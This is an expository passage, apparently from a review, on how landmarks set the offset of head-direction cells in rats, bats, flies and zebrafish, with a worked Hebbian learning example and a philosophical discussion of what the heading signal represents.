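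The experimenters then disoriented all the rats before recording, so both groups faced the same test. The card controlled the head-direction cells much more weakly in the rats that had been disoriented during training. Their place cells often rotated away from the card too, and the two kinds of cell stayed strongly coupled. A low ratio in a cue rotation may therefore reflect the animal's history with the cue rather than the type of cue. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* makes the related point that a card in a new enclosure sets the orientation of the cells only once the environment is familiar.

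### When cues disagree

In *Weighted cue integration in the rodent head direction system* (2014), Knight and colleagues varied the angle between a landmark and the background cues, meaning everything else the rat could use to tell which way it faced. If the brain averages cues according to their reliability, the preferred directions should fall between those indicated by the landmark and by the background cues. In a ring attractor, the stronger cue alone should determine the bump's position.

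When the conflict was small, the cells mostly followed the landmark. As the conflict grew, they became more likely to settle at a compromise. Rats facing a large conflict for the first time followed the landmark more closely than experienced rats did, which again suggests that the animals learn how far to trust it.

Head-direction cells can realign with a moved landmark in about 80 milliseconds. Zugaro and colleagues (2003), in *Rapid spatial reorientation and head direction cells*, measured this in the rat's thalamus by moving a landmark in darkness and timing the cells' update after the lights came back on.

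In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) followed the process in many more cells. They used a miniature microscope to record up to 255 cells at a time in the anterodorsal thalamus of mice, where most cells are head-direction cells. The mice stood on a platform 20 cm wide, surrounded by a circular screen that was black except for one white vertical stripe. A program estimated the heading from the cells' activity with a median error of about 6 degrees. Only 3 of the 12 mice prepared yielded enough cells, so the findings come from few animals.

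After a baseline recording, Ajabi and colleagues switched the stripe off for two minutes and then showed it 90 degrees away for two minutes, repeating this four times. Unlike in the standard procedure, the mouse stayed in place, so they could watch the offset change. The representation turned through all the intermediate angles towards the stripe's new position, and no second bump appeared. Some of these resets took more than 30 seconds. They suggest that differences in behaviour, habituation or the shape of the set-up may explain why their resets were slower than those in earlier studies.

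The bump's position changed, and so did the cells' total activity relative to baseline, which Ajabi and colleagues call network gain. (This differs from the cue-control ratio, which some researchers also call gain.) They divided the resets of between 70 and 110 degrees into 22 fast ones and 20 slow ones. Gain was similar in both groups before the stripe reappeared, but soon afterwards it fell further in the fast group. It was also lower in resets that covered a larger angle, regardless of their speed. With a ring model that included gain, they could tell fast resets from slow ones 71% of the time.

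A drop in gain may allow the bump to move. But nobody changed the gain directly in this experiment, so a large mismatch between the bump and the stripe may instead lower the activity and, separately, speed up the turn.

The stripe's earlier position still influenced the representation in the dark. When the screen went black after the mice had seen the shifted stripe for only 20 seconds, the representation drifted strongly back towards its baseline orientation. After two minutes with the shifted stripe, this drift back was much weaker. The measured shift can therefore depend on how long the animal has spent with the rotated cue, and drift in the dark is not always random.

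In a final test, the stripe circled the mice continuously for seven minutes at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, making 1¾ or 3½ full turns. The representation followed it throughout, even though the mice's signals about their own turning contradicted the stripe's movement. When the stripe disappeared, the representation kept turning in the same direction at a similar speed and began to settle as it approached the baseline orientation.

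### Partial shifts

A partial shift like that of the invented rat 2 can arise in at least three ways. The ring may have settled at a compromise, as in the larger conflicts that Knight and colleagues tested. The reset may have been unfinished for part of the recording. Or the experimenter may have averaged over sessions in which the ring followed the card and sessions in which it did not. If the cells turn 90 degrees in seven sessions and do not turn in three, the average is 63 degrees, although no cell shifted by 63 degrees in any session.

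*Entorhinal-retrosplenial circuits for allocentric-egocentric transformation of boundary coding* reports an experiment with four blue lights on one side of a maze as landmarks. The experimenters rotated the whole set-up by 90 degrees. The preferred directions of all 28 head-direction cells turned, but the median shift was 62.9 degrees, or 0.70 of the rotation. When the set-up returned to its original position, so did the preferred directions. A mixture of full shifts and no shifts is an unlikely explanation, because the median would then have been close to either 90 or 0 degrees. The unrotated room probably still influenced the ring.

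The choice of object also affects the result. *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers over head direction* describes 30 cells from five rats. Most cells followed a card through a 90-degree rotation, but some that had followed the card fully turned less far when the experimenters rotated a barrier instead.

An offset that changes during a recording can also make a cell appear to have two preferred directions when it has only one at any moment. The cells Taube and colleagues recorded fired over a range of about 83 degrees on average. If such a cell spends half the session at one offset and half at another 90 degrees away, its two firing ranges do not overlap, and the tuning curve for the whole session has two separate peaks. To rule this out, one can draw tuning curves for shorter periods or check whether other cells recorded at the same time also developed second peaks.

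### Cells that do not turn with the rest

Some cells have two preferred directions even after such checks. The clearest cases come from experiments with duplicated landmarks. Two identical cards on opposite walls of a cylinder make it look the same after a half turn. The cards then narrow the offset to two values 180 degrees apart, and the bump can be at only one of the corresponding places at a time. A cell that responds more directly to the landmarks can fire in both directions.

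*Landmark-modulated directional coding in postrhinal cortex* (LaChance et al., 2022) reports cells of this kind in the postrhinal cortex, a region that processes visual scenes. The cells had one preferred direction when there was one familiar landmark. Unlike classic head-direction cells, which keep a single preferred direction, they developed a second after the experimenters duplicated the landmark along another wall.

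The retrosplenial cortex, which passes sensory information to the head-direction system, also contains such cells. *Landmark-Based Updating of the Head Direction System by Retrosplenial Cortex* (Page and Jeffery, 2018) describes cells that Jacob and colleagues recorded in two compartments facing opposite ways. Some cells followed the cues in each compartment rather than the rest of the head-direction system, so their preferred directions in the two compartments were opposite. Others had two opposite peaks within each compartment. Neither group kept its directional tuning in an open field, although ordinary head-direction cells do.

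*Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region are not constrained by attractor network dynamics* reaches a similar conclusion about cells in another area near the hippocampus. When the landmarks changed, these cells often changed their tuning independently of one another. An experimenter who happened to record five of them could get results like those of rat 3 and wrongly conclude that the animal's ring had broken.

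Not every cell in these regions is an exception. *Retrosplenial and postsubicular head direction cells compared* reports on rats in an arena with two opposing landmarks that were easy, moderately hard or very hard to tell apart. In both regions, the head-direction cells had a single peak and distinguished the landmarks better when these looked more different. In *Coordinated head direction representations in mouse anterodorsal thalamic nucleus and retrosplenial cortex*, van der Goes, Voigts and colleagues (2024) likewise found that signals in the thalamic nucleus and retrosplenial cortex stayed aligned with each other as a visual cue rotated.

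A cell with two peaks can still be part of the ring. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head-Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* describes 13 cells that had two preferred directions without any duplicated landmark. When the visual cue turned, both peaks turned with it, the angle between them stayed the same, and single-peaked cells recorded alongside them shifted coherently. We can identify a cell as part of the ring by whether its tuning shifts with that of the other cells when the offset changes, but its number of peaks is a poor guide.

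The animal's behaviour does not always follow the landmark either. In *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, animals learned to find a goal zone in a room with a cue card. The experimenters then moved the card to an adjacent wall or duplicated it, but always put the animals down in the same place, facing north. The animals mostly kept going to the correct zone despite these changes. The card might still control the behaviour of disoriented animals.

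### Testing for a magnetic anchor

All these experiments move a local landmark. Two studies instead changed the magnetic field itself.

Tryon and colleagues (2012) changed the polarity of the magnetic field around a recording enclosure and found no effect on the directions signalled by rats' head-direction cells. The rats might have been ignoring the field, so a second experiment required them to use its polarity to choose correctly in a maze. After 28 days of training, they performed no better than chance.

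*Rapid Learning of Magnetic Compass Direction by C57BL/6 Mice* points out that Tryon and colleagues worked in total darkness, whereas the magnetic sense of birds and amphibians appears to depend on light. If rats had a similar sense, it could not have operated in the dark. The laboratory was also unshielded, so stray electromagnetic fields could have interfered. The test is therefore strong evidence against a magnetic anchor that works in the dark, but much weaker evidence against one that needs light. A light-dependent anchor would still have to be weak, since a cue card can override it in a lit laboratory.

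Palgi and colleagues ran a separate magnetic test on two Egyptian fruit bats in a 180-metre flight tunnel in Israel. Electromagnetic coils altered the magnetic field along a short stretch of the tunnel. The bats did not change their speed or echolocation rate there, and only 2 of 103 place-cell responses differed between flights with the coils on and off, no more than expected by chance. Because the recordings came from place cells in the hippocampus, they do not test the offset of the head-direction ring.

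### A compass on an island

The island recordings test the ring itself. Palgi and colleagues found 97 head-direction cells there, 24% of the 406 neurons they recorded. A satellite receiver in the recording device measured flight direction with an error of about 3 degrees. Flight direction is closely related to head direction but not identical to it.

The bats could never see the whole island, because cliffs, boulders and tents blocked parts of it. Each cell's preferred direction might therefore have differed from one set of landmarks to another. To test this, the researchers divided the island into overlapping 40-metre squares and measured the cells' tuning in each. For the 62 cells with enough data, the median correlation between the tuning inside a square and the tuning outside it was about 0.75.

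The researchers also compared flights near the western shore with flights near the southern one. The two shores are roughly perpendicular, so a compass that aligned with the nearest shore would have turned by about 90 degrees. The median difference was less than 30 degrees. Thirty-two other neurons had some local tuning but no overall preference, and their tuning was much weaker than that of the head-direction cells. The researchers found no convincing example of a mosaic cell.

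A single nearby landmark could not have produced this stability, because the preferred directions would have converged on it. The bats must have combined several landmarks or used something far away.

The evidence against the Moon and stars as anchors comes from 20 cells in four bats that had enough data both with and without a visible Moon. For half of the cells, the Moon was below the horizon in the comparison flights, and for the other half, clouds covered the Moon and stars. The median correlation between each cell's two tuning curves was 0.84. The bats may still have used the sky at first, since five of the six could see the Moon and stars on their first night outdoors. Palgi and colleagues suggest that the sky could have helped the bats learn how the landmarks were arranged, after which they no longer needed it.

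The comparison with the tent matters most for the question of a global anchor. The tent measured 5 by 3.5 metres and had its own landmarks. Nineteen cells had usable data from both inside and outside it. The differences between their preferred directions in the two places were indistinguishable from chance (Rayleigh test, *P* = 0.38).

Palgi and colleagues call this both a rotation and a random remapping. In a rotation, all the cells recorded together shift by the same angle, so only the offset changes. In a random remapping, each cell shifts by its own angle, so the ring is not preserved. Pooling cells from different bats and nights cannot distinguish the two, because an even spread would also result if each ring rotated as a whole by a different angle. Either way, the tent result is evidence against an Earth-fixed anchor that controls the cells in both places.

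The bats' compass was thus stable relative to true north, but not necessarily anchored to it. The island does not turn on the Earth's surface, so a cell that keeps the same direction relative to the island also keeps it relative to the pole. Palgi and colleagues use "global compass" to mean one that stays constant across the whole island. The preferred directions covered the circle evenly (*P* = 0.67 on a test for uniformity), so the cells did not favour north either.

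A cue rotation would distinguish the two frames, but experimenters can't rotate an island's landmarks. Recording the same cells on a second island would be a close substitute. If the cells' preferred directions kept the same angle to north from the first flight there, before the bats had learned any landmarks, the local landmarks could not explain the match.

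## Finding out how a landmark comes to set the offset

Cue rotations show that a landmark can control the offset, but not how it comes to do so. The fruit fly is the best animal for studying this because researchers can image its whole ring at once, record from single neurons in it, and use light to put the bump wherever they want.

### From the eye to the ring

The compass neurons that make up the fly's ring get much of their visual input from "ring neurons", a separate group named for the shape of its axons (output fibres). Ring neurons do not carry the bump. Each one responds to objects in one part of the fly's view, and its axon runs around the doughnut-shaped structure, overlapping with the branches of every compass neuron. Ring neurons are inhibitory, so an active one makes the compass neurons it connects to less likely to fire.

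If all these connections were equally strong, an object would inhibit every compass neuron by the same amount wherever it appeared, and the ring would receive no information about the object's position. Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, tested whether the strengths differ. They recorded from 73 compass neurons in 68 flies while a bright vertical bar flashed for half a second at random positions. In almost every neuron, the bar caused inhibition at some positions and none at others. Silencing ring neurons weakened this inhibition, confirming that it came from them.

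The pattern varied from fly to fly. Among 21 neurons whose place on the ring was known, that place did not predict which bar position inhibited the neuron most. The flies seem to share one set of possible connections but differ in which connections are strong.

Fisher and colleagues also let flies walk in virtual reality, where the bar moved around the fly as it turned. In most of the 40 neurons they compared, the heading tuning matched the response to the flashes, in that a neuron fired most at the headings that put the bar where it inhibited the neuron least. Heading tuning also depends on the fly's turn signals, so something must align the visual input with them.

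### A learning rule in numbers

Skaggs and colleagues had already proposed in 1995 that the rat learns this match by Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes, usually by getting stronger, when the neurons at both ends are active together. For inhibitory neurons, the useful change is for the connection to get weaker. *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes* (Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule in a model of the fly, where inhibition weakens when a ring neuron and a compass neuron are active together and strengthens when the compass neuron is active alone.

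A simplified version fits on one line. Let *w* be the strength of the inhibition from one ring neuron to one compass neuron, between 0 and 1. Let *c* be 1 if the compass neuron is active and 0 if it is silent, and let *r* be the same for the ring neuron. At each step, *w* changes by

Δ*w* = *η* · *c* · (1 − *r* − *w*)

where *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is ½, a connection onto an active compass neuron moves halfway to 0 when its ring neuron is active and halfway to 1 when it isn't. Connections onto silent compass neurons stay as they are.

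In a simple example, four compass neurons, numbered 0 to 3, are spaced 90 degrees apart on a ring. Four ring neurons, A to D, each respond to a landmark in a different one of four positions around the fly, and a full turn to the right activates them in that order. All the weights start at 0.5, so the landmark has no influence on the bump.

Suppose the landmark is at A and the bump happens to be on neuron 1. The inhibition from A to neuron 1 falls to 0.25, while the inhibition from B, C and D to neuron 1 rises to 0.75. The fly then turns right 90 degrees. Its turn signals push the bump to neuron 2 and the landmark moves to B, so the inhibition from B to neuron 2 falls. After one full turn, the weights are as follows.

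| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.25** |
| Neuron 1 | **0.25** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.75 | **0.25** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.25** | 0.75 |

A second turn takes the weak connections to 0.125 and the strong ones to 0.875. If the bump then drifts to neuron 3 in the dark and the lights come back on with the landmark at A, neuron 1 receives far less inhibition than the others. The bump therefore tends to return to neuron 1, so the landmark restores the offset that first arose by chance.

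If the bump had started on neuron 0, 2 or 3, the same steps would have put the weak connections in different cells of the table, and the result would have been just as stable. The starting weights and the rule favor no particular offset, so the bump's first position alone determines which one develops. In simulations that start with random weights, like those of Kim and colleagues, some offsets may be slightly favored from the start, but which ones is again random.

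The rule also predicts the effects of two experimental interventions, both starting from the weights after two normal turns. The next table gives the inhibition each compass neuron receives when one landmark is at A.

| Training | Neuron 0 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two normal turns | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Then one turn with the bump forced 90° further on | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
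| Then two turns with the bump forced 90° further on | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Then two turns with an identical landmark added opposite | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

After one forced turn, neuron 2 already receives the least inhibition, so the landmark favours the new offset, and a second forced turn increases the difference in inhibition. Adding an identical landmark instead leaves neuron 3 with nearly as little inhibition as neuron 1, although they are on opposite sides of the ring, so a single landmark could later hold the bump at either place. Real learning is slower, but experiments on flies have produced both effects.

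### Changing a fly's offset

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) imaged the ring in 15 flies walking on a floating ball inside a curved screen. A bright stripe on the screen moved as the fly turned, and the bump followed it. The offset between the stripe and the bump differed from fly to fly. In a given fly, the offset occasionally changed between trials but seldom during one.

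Fixed wiring from each part of the eye to a particular part of the ring could not easily produce such differences. But the differences don't prove that flies learn their offsets, because an unstable ring could also settle in different places. A better test is to choose a new offset in advance and see whether the fly adopts it.

Kim and colleagues did this with flies that flew in place with their heads fixed. They used light to create an artificial bump at eight places around the ring in turn, for about two seconds each. Every time they moved the bump, they rotated the visual scene by the same angle, which kept the offset between the two constant at a value they had chosen. After five minutes they switched off the stimulation and gave the fly control of the scene again.

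In the one-minute trials that followed, the bump kept the new offset. Kim and colleagues ran 25 trials in 14 flies with a single stripe and 19 in 10 flies with a natural scene, and in both sets the average shift was indistinguishable from the imposed shift. The procedure did not shift the offset in flies whose compass neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, or when the team moved the artificial bump in darkness. The offset therefore changes when the bump and the scene occur together, as the learning rule requires. The artificial activity was about 13% stronger than normal, which might have exaggerated the learning, but flies can also acquire a second offset without any stimulation.

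A fly can learn a new offset without making a full turn. When Kim and colleagues moved the artificial bump through only half of the ring, 6 of 10 flies adopted the new offset for the whole ring. When they moved it through only 60 degrees, 7 of 20 did. Learning can spread from one part of the ring because turn signals carry the bump into the rest at the new offset, and the fly learns the remaining pairings as it turns. This matches the symmetry argument, in which a turn signal and one labelled cell are enough to fix the labels of all the other cells.

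Kim and colleagues also imposed a mirror-image pairing for ten minutes, moving the bump one way around the ring while the scene moved as if the fly had turned the other way. Afterwards, the scene could drive the bump backwards, so the learning rule does not exclude reflections. In their model, the fly's turn signals eventually corrected the reversed map, but the trials in real flies were too short to show whether this happens in the brain.

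Seelig and Jayaraman tested two landmarks without creating an artificial bump. They showed flies two identical stripes, placed to correspond to opposite sides of the ring. The flies still had only one bump, which usually stayed locked to one stripe but in a few cases switched to the other offset.

Fisher and colleagues gave 19 flies much more experience of such a scene. The flies spent at least 10 minutes with one bar, 20 minutes with two bars on opposite sides, and then at least 4 minutes with one bar again. While both bars were present, the offset switched back and forth between two values about 180 degrees apart. When a fly turned full circle, its bump often passed twice over the same half of the ring and skipped the other half. Turn signals alone would have moved the bump once around the whole ring, so the bars were overriding those signals.

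When one bar disappeared, the old offset sometimes returned at once. But in about half of the experiments, the offset either kept switching for several minutes or settled at a new value. This matches the prediction in the last row of the table, because one landmark now weakly inhibits two opposite places on the ring.

Fisher and colleagues then used electrodes to test whether seeing two bars is enough to change a compass neuron's visual input. They recorded from 22 neurons before and after 12 minutes with the two bars. Neurons whose activity had varied strongly with heading during this training tended to change the most in their responses to the flashing bar. Other neurons' activity had hardly varied, possibly because the bump had skipped their part of the ring, and their responses stayed almost the same. All the flies had seen two bars, so the change must also depend on the compass neuron's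 own activity. However, only four neurons changed clearly more than any neuron in the control flies, so this evidence is weaker than the imaging evidence.

### When the fly learns

A fly that holds a straight course sees the landmark in the same place for a long time. A rule that is always active would keep adjusting the connections for that one view, and the map would become uneven.

Dopamine, a chemical that affects how readily connections change, seems to limit this problem. Fisher, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine promotes head direction plasticity during orienting movements*, studied four neurons that release it in the fly's ring. In 13 flies walking in darkness, the activity of these neurons increased nearly linearly with turning speed. When the researchers made the learning rate in a model proportional to turning speed, the weights became more regular than with a constant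 rate. In the simplified rule, this means making *η* close to 0 when the fly isn't turning.

They also activated the dopamine neurons artificially while a landmark circled 20 flies. Afterwards, the bump followed the landmark more accurately, and the improvement lasted for more than ten minutes. The bump's accuracy did not improve in 18 flies without the activation or in 19 flies whose dopamine neurons were activated in the dark. When they silenced the dopamine neurons in another group of flies, a landmark the flies had experienced in virtual reality had less influence on the bump.

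The overall offset changed no more when the neurons were activated than it did in control flies. A few individual neurons switched to a different preferred landmark position, as expected if an uneven map becomes more orderly. Dopamine thus affects when and how strongly a landmark gains control, while the offset depends on where the bump and the landmark are during learning.

### Cutting the anchor in zebrafish

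Early recordings from larval zebrafish showed no effect of visual feedback on the bump, probably because the experimenters showed their images below the fish. Tanaka and Portugues (2025), in *Plastic landmark anchoring in zebrafish compass neurons*, surrounded the larvae with a scene that extended overhead and included a sun-like patch of light. In 15 of 25 fish, the bump followed the orientation of the scene significantly better than chance. As in flies, the mapping differed between animals, so the cells that fired at a particular scene orientation could be on the left side of the brain in one fish and on the right in another.

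In another experiment, 25 fish saw one sun for 12 minutes, two suns on opposite sides for 12 minutes, and one sun again for 6 minutes. While both suns were present, turning the scene by 180 degrees made it look the same as before, and the bump went all the way around the ring. Tanaka and Portugues had expected the bump to switch between two offsets. If *θ* is the orientation of the scene, the bump's position followed 2*θ* rather than *θ*, and this fit was significant in 17 of the 25 fish.

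With one sun, two cells on opposite sides of the fish's ring fire at scene orientations 180 degrees apart. With two suns, one cell might fire at 0 and 180 degrees and the other at 90 and 270, so the two are still never active together. Tanaka and Portugues think that the strong inhibition between opposite cells forces them to learn views that are as different as possible. The wiring allows this because each visual axon reaches cells all around the ring and so imposes no order on them.

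The bump's position minus the heading is no longer constant in such a fish, so the ring has no offset in the usual sense. The relations among its cells remained intact, but a quarter of the way around the ring corresponded to an eighth of a turn of the scene. The ring's shape can therefore fix the angles between headings only if the inputs that move the bump preserve those angles, and a misleading landmark can prevent this.

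One possible reason the flies' maps didn't stretch like the fish's is that the flies turned the scene themselves, so their turn signals kept moving the bump by the normal angle. The fish made mostly weak turns, and the experimenters produced much of the rotation. Without a usable landmark, visual motion moved the fish's bump only about half as far as the scene, so it would have done little to keep the map from stretching.

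When one of the two suns disappeared, the bump spent more time far from its original alignment than it had before training. A control group that saw only one sun throughout showed no similar change. The fish had therefore learned something from seeing two suns, and it persisted after one disappeared.

Tanaka and Portugues next looked for how information about landmarks reaches the ring. They suspected that it came through the habenula, a small structure near the top of the brain. The left habenula contains many cells that respond to light, and the axons of these cells spread across the region where the head-direction cells have their branches. They used a laser to cut the axons from the left habenula in one group of fish and those from the right habenula in a control group.

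Cutting the left, visual side greatly reduced the alignment between the bump and the scene. Alignment fell more than in the control group both when the scene rotated smoothly (13 fish against 15, *P* = 0.012) and when it jumped (12 against 13, *P* = 0.014). In the example fish, the bump was still clearly visible. Visual motion could still move it.

After the cut, the fish's ring still produced a bump and could still update it, but the bump no longer had a fixed relation to the scene. The landmark signal therefore did not create the bump, since cutting the pathway would then have removed it. The cut is stronger evidence of this than recordings in darkness, because the landmark was still in front of the fish and only its route to the ring was missing.

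### Landmark signals in the mammalian brain

Evidence suggests that the retrosplenial cortex is an important entry point for landmark information in mammals. Yan, Burgess and Bicanski (2021), in *A model of head direction and landmark coding in complex environments*, cite lesions to the part of this region with the most visual connections, after which the head-direction signal survived but became unstable over time, as expected if landmarks no longer anchored it. Sit and Goard (2023), in *Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex*, found that the mouse's retrosplenial cortex receives distinct signals from visual areas and from the thalamus, and that it contains neurons that align the two. From there, landmark information probably passes to the postsubiculum and then back to the deeper parts of the head-direction system.

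Several models describe what might happen along this route. Page, Walters and colleagues (2013), in *A theoretical account of cue averaging in the rodent head direction system*, tried to explain the compromises that Knight and colleagues had found when a landmark and other cues disagreed. In the simulations, the conflict changes the connections from the visual input to the head-direction cells, which shifts the preferred directions of some of those cells. On this account, a compromise could result from a landmark mapping that is changing during the recording, as well as from the brain averaging the cues at each moment.

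A nearby landmark's bearing also changes when the animal moves without turning, which is a harder problem for any model. A circuit that maps the bearing straight onto the ring would move the bump as if the animal had turned. Yet preferred directions stayed parallel across the floor of the small cylinder used by Taube and colleagues. Turn signals may have held the bump steady while the errors from the landmark averaged out, but the result is hard to explain with a model that can't correct for position.

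Yan and colleagues set this problem aside by treating every landmark as distant. Their model instead addresses rooms with many landmarks. Each of its "abstract landmark-bearing" cells learns the whole view at one orientation rather than the bearing of a single object. Two identical red objects on opposite walls would be ambiguous alone, but a blue one elsewhere makes the two views different. The learning rule can also drop landmarks that prove unstable and add new stable ones.

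Bicanski and Burgess proposed a solution for nearby landmarks in 2016. In their model, some retrosplenial cells respond to a combination of heading and location. If a card hangs in the middle of the north wall, a rat looking straight at it from the centre of the room faces north, but a rat looking at it from near the west wall faces roughly north-east. Cells that are active in only one of these places can learn the right heading for that place. However, the animal must already know where it is, and it must learn a separate association for each location. Yan and colleagues note that their model could include such cells.

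In Page and colleagues' model, a bearing that changes as the rat walks would presumably count as another conflict between the landmark and the turn signals, and the landmark mapping might then begin to shift even though the landmark had not moved. Page and Jeffery focus on how the brain judges whether a landmark is stable. A system that makes this judgement would come to favour distant landmarks.

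The fly may not need to judge separately which objects can serve as landmarks. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, learning took minutes, and distant objects gained control of the bump while nearby ones did not, because a nearby object never kept a constant relation to the bump for long enough. But if a nearby object is already mapped, their model cannot correct for the fly's movement past it. They therefore suggest that the fly's ring may be only a "local" compass, which tracks the angle to an object rather than a direction that holds everywhere.

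### Describing an anchor

A full account of an anchor has to state what sets it, how fast it works, what can reset it, and what happens when the cue is ambiguous.

An explanation of what sets the anchor must name both the cue and the pathway through which it acts. Researchers can identify the cue by rotating it, but to identify the pathway they have to intervene inside the brain. They have done this in the fly by pairing a scene with an artificial bump, and in the fish by cutting axons. The evidence in mammals is less specific because a lesion of the retrosplenial cortex damages many connections at once.

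The flies took minutes to learn a new offset, but a landmark that already sets the offset can correct the bump much faster. Seelig and Jayaraman made the stripe jump by 60 or 120 degrees, 50 times in 6 flies, and the bump generally moved to restore the old offset, sometimes rapidly and sometimes much more slowly, even within one trial. A brief test with a familiar landmark therefore measures correction and may provide no information about learning.

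A fly can keep the offset it learned for one scene after learning another. Kim and colleagues alternated two natural scenes, a forest and an open space, in ten flies. The offset usually changed with the scene, but when the first scene came back, the offset returned to the same value or one close to it. The simplified rule above cannot explain this because it strengthens the inhibition from every silent ring neuron, so learning the open space would gradually overwrite the forest's offset. In the version that Kim and colleagues prefer for storing several scenes, only the connections from active ring neurons change. Each scene can then keep its own offset if the two scenes activate sufficiently different ring neurons.

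Whether a cue is ambiguous depends on what the animal's visual neurons can distinguish. Kim and colleagues showed flies four identical horizontal bars, evenly spaced around them. The bump could not follow the scene reliably when all the bars were at the same height, but it could when they were at different heights with the same horizontal spacing.

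## Deciding what fixes content once the shape has been used

We can know a ring's shape, its offset in every room and the landmark that sets the offset, and still not know what the bump represents. It could represent north, the direction of the white card, or only "the same heading as a minute ago". Philosophers disagree about what would settle the question, and their theories are easiest to compare when applied to the same examples.

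### Four test cases

1. The turned card. A white card hangs on the north side of a cylinder that a rat knows well. When the rat faces the card, the bump sits at a place on the ring that we can call *P*. While the rat is away, an experimenter moves the card to the east side. The rat returns, the ring follows the card, and the rat now faces east with its bump at *P*.
2. The new room. A disoriented rat enters a room it has never seen. The bump happens to settle at *P* while the rat faces south-west, and the room's landmarks begin to hold it there.
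3. The two flies. Two flies walk with a bright bar 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead. Their offsets differ by 120 degrees, so their bumps sit at different places, but they behave identically.
4. The two cards. Identical cards hang on the north and south walls. The ring switches between two offsets, so the bump is sometimes at *P* when the rat faces north and sometimes when it faces south.

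Each case is an invented, simplified version of a real experiment. The verdicts come from applying the philosophers' theories to these cases and are not claims the philosophers made.

### Content from shape alone

If content comes only from the ring's shape, the symmetry argument shows that it is fixed only up to a rotation or reflection. When the card is turned, the bump at *P* cannot be wrong, because moving the card changed no angle on the ring. In the new room, *P* represents what it represented in the old one, which is only its angles to the other places on the ring. The two flies do not differ in content, but neither do any two single states on an evenly wired ring. In the case with two cards, nothing about the shape favours north over south. The theory gives definite answers only about pairs of states. For example, bumps 90 degrees apart represent headings 90 degrees apart in every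 room and every fly.

A rat whose ring has slipped by 40 degrees will walk 40 degrees wide of its food, but the slip leaves the relations within the ring unchanged, so a purely structural theory can't count it as an error. A defender of the theory can add the rat's stored direction for the food to the structure. The angle between the current bump and the stored direction is then 40 degrees off, and the theory can count the slip as an error. But turning the ring and the memory together would still leave every relation unchanged, so even the larger structure doesn't determine which direction in the world each bump position represents.

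### Content from what the state goes with

On causal or informational theories, a state represents the condition that it reliably accompanies. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines the underlying relation: a state carries information about a condition if the condition is more likely when the state occurs, and if this holds for a single underlying reason rather than by accident.

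This works well for the two flies. In each fly, the bump's position reliably correlates with the bar being 30 degrees to the left, so different positions on the two rings have the same content.

The case with two cards is harder. Suppose the rat faces eight directions equally often, so the probability of north is 1/8. When the bump is at *P*, the probabilities of north and south each rise to 1/2, and the probability of "north or south" rises from 1/4 to 1. The bump carries information about all three conditions, but it correlates most strongly with the last. If the strongest correlation fixed the content, the bump at *P* would represent "north or south" and would never be wrong, even when it sent the rat to the wrong end of the room. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It is general, because "this or that" can never be less probable than "this".

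For the turned card, the content of *P* depends on which days are counted. If the card hung in the north on 99 days out of 100, then over all the days *P* coincided with facing north 99% of the time and with facing the card 100% of the time. The correlation with the card is stronger, so the card is the content and the rat is not in error. If only the training days count, before anyone moved the card, the two correlations are equally strong because the card was always in the north, and the theory does not determine which of the two is the content.

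In the new room, only a few seconds of history are available to a theory based on past frequencies alone. A theory based on where the bump would sit if the rat kept turning in this room gives a better answer: *P* represents south-west as soon as the landmarks hold the offset.

A critic can fairly object that the choice of conditions determines the content, so a theorist can always pick conditions that yield the content they want. The best reply is to set the conditions by how the animal uses the state and whether that use has benefited it, since these facts don't depend on the theorist.

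### Steering without north

The use of a heading signal is best understood in the fruit fly. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put tethered flies on a floating ball in a virtual world. Its only landmark was a vertical blue bar that behaved like a distant object such as the sun. Flies in this set-up choose a seemingly arbitrary bearing to the bar and hold it for hundreds of body lengths.

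To hold a bearing, a fly has to compare its current heading with its goal heading. Mussells Pires and colleagues found a second bump of activity, which tracks the goal, in a neighboring structure whose columns also cover 360 degrees. They separated it from the heading bump by jumping the bar 90 degrees and holding it there for two seconds. In trials where the fly then turned back to its old bearing, the heading bump had moved by about 90 degrees (14 trials in 5 flies), while the goal bump had on average stayed where it was (17 trials in 7 flies).

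Now let *h* be the fly's heading and *g* its goal, both measured from the same outside reference, and let *d* be the offset. The heading bump sits at *h* + *d*. If the goal has the same offset, its bump sits at *g* + *d*. The turn that the fly needs is the difference between them:

turn = (*g* + *d*) − (*h* + *d*) = *g* − *h*

A positive result, once brought between −180 and 180 degrees as before, means a right turn.

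If a fly's heading is 140 degrees, its goal is 100 and the offset is 60, the bumps sit at 200 and 160, so the fly should turn 40 degrees to the left. With an offset of 250 degrees, the bumps sit at 30 and 350. Subtracting the heading bump from the goal bump gives 320 degrees, which is again a turn of 40 degrees to the left. The offset cancels whatever its value, so no part of the fly's brain has to register it. The fly succeeds when its heading matches its goal, regardless of which direction the rings' shared zero represents.

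The argument depends on the two bumps sharing an offset, and there is evidence that they do. In 16 flies, Mussells Pires and colleagues used a laser to place the goal bump at one of two sites about half the structure's width apart. The flies took up headings that differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the expected half turn. But different flies headed in different directions relative to the bar when the bump was placed at the same site, as they should if each fly's goal has the same individual offset as its heading.

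Subtracting two angles is not something that a single neuron in this circuit can do. The comparison falls to 24 steering cells arranged in twelve pairs, with one cell of each pair promoting right turns and the other left turns. In the model that Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted to their recordings, the firing rate of a steering cell is

*f*(cos(*H* − *H*₀) + *k* cos(*G* − *G*₀))

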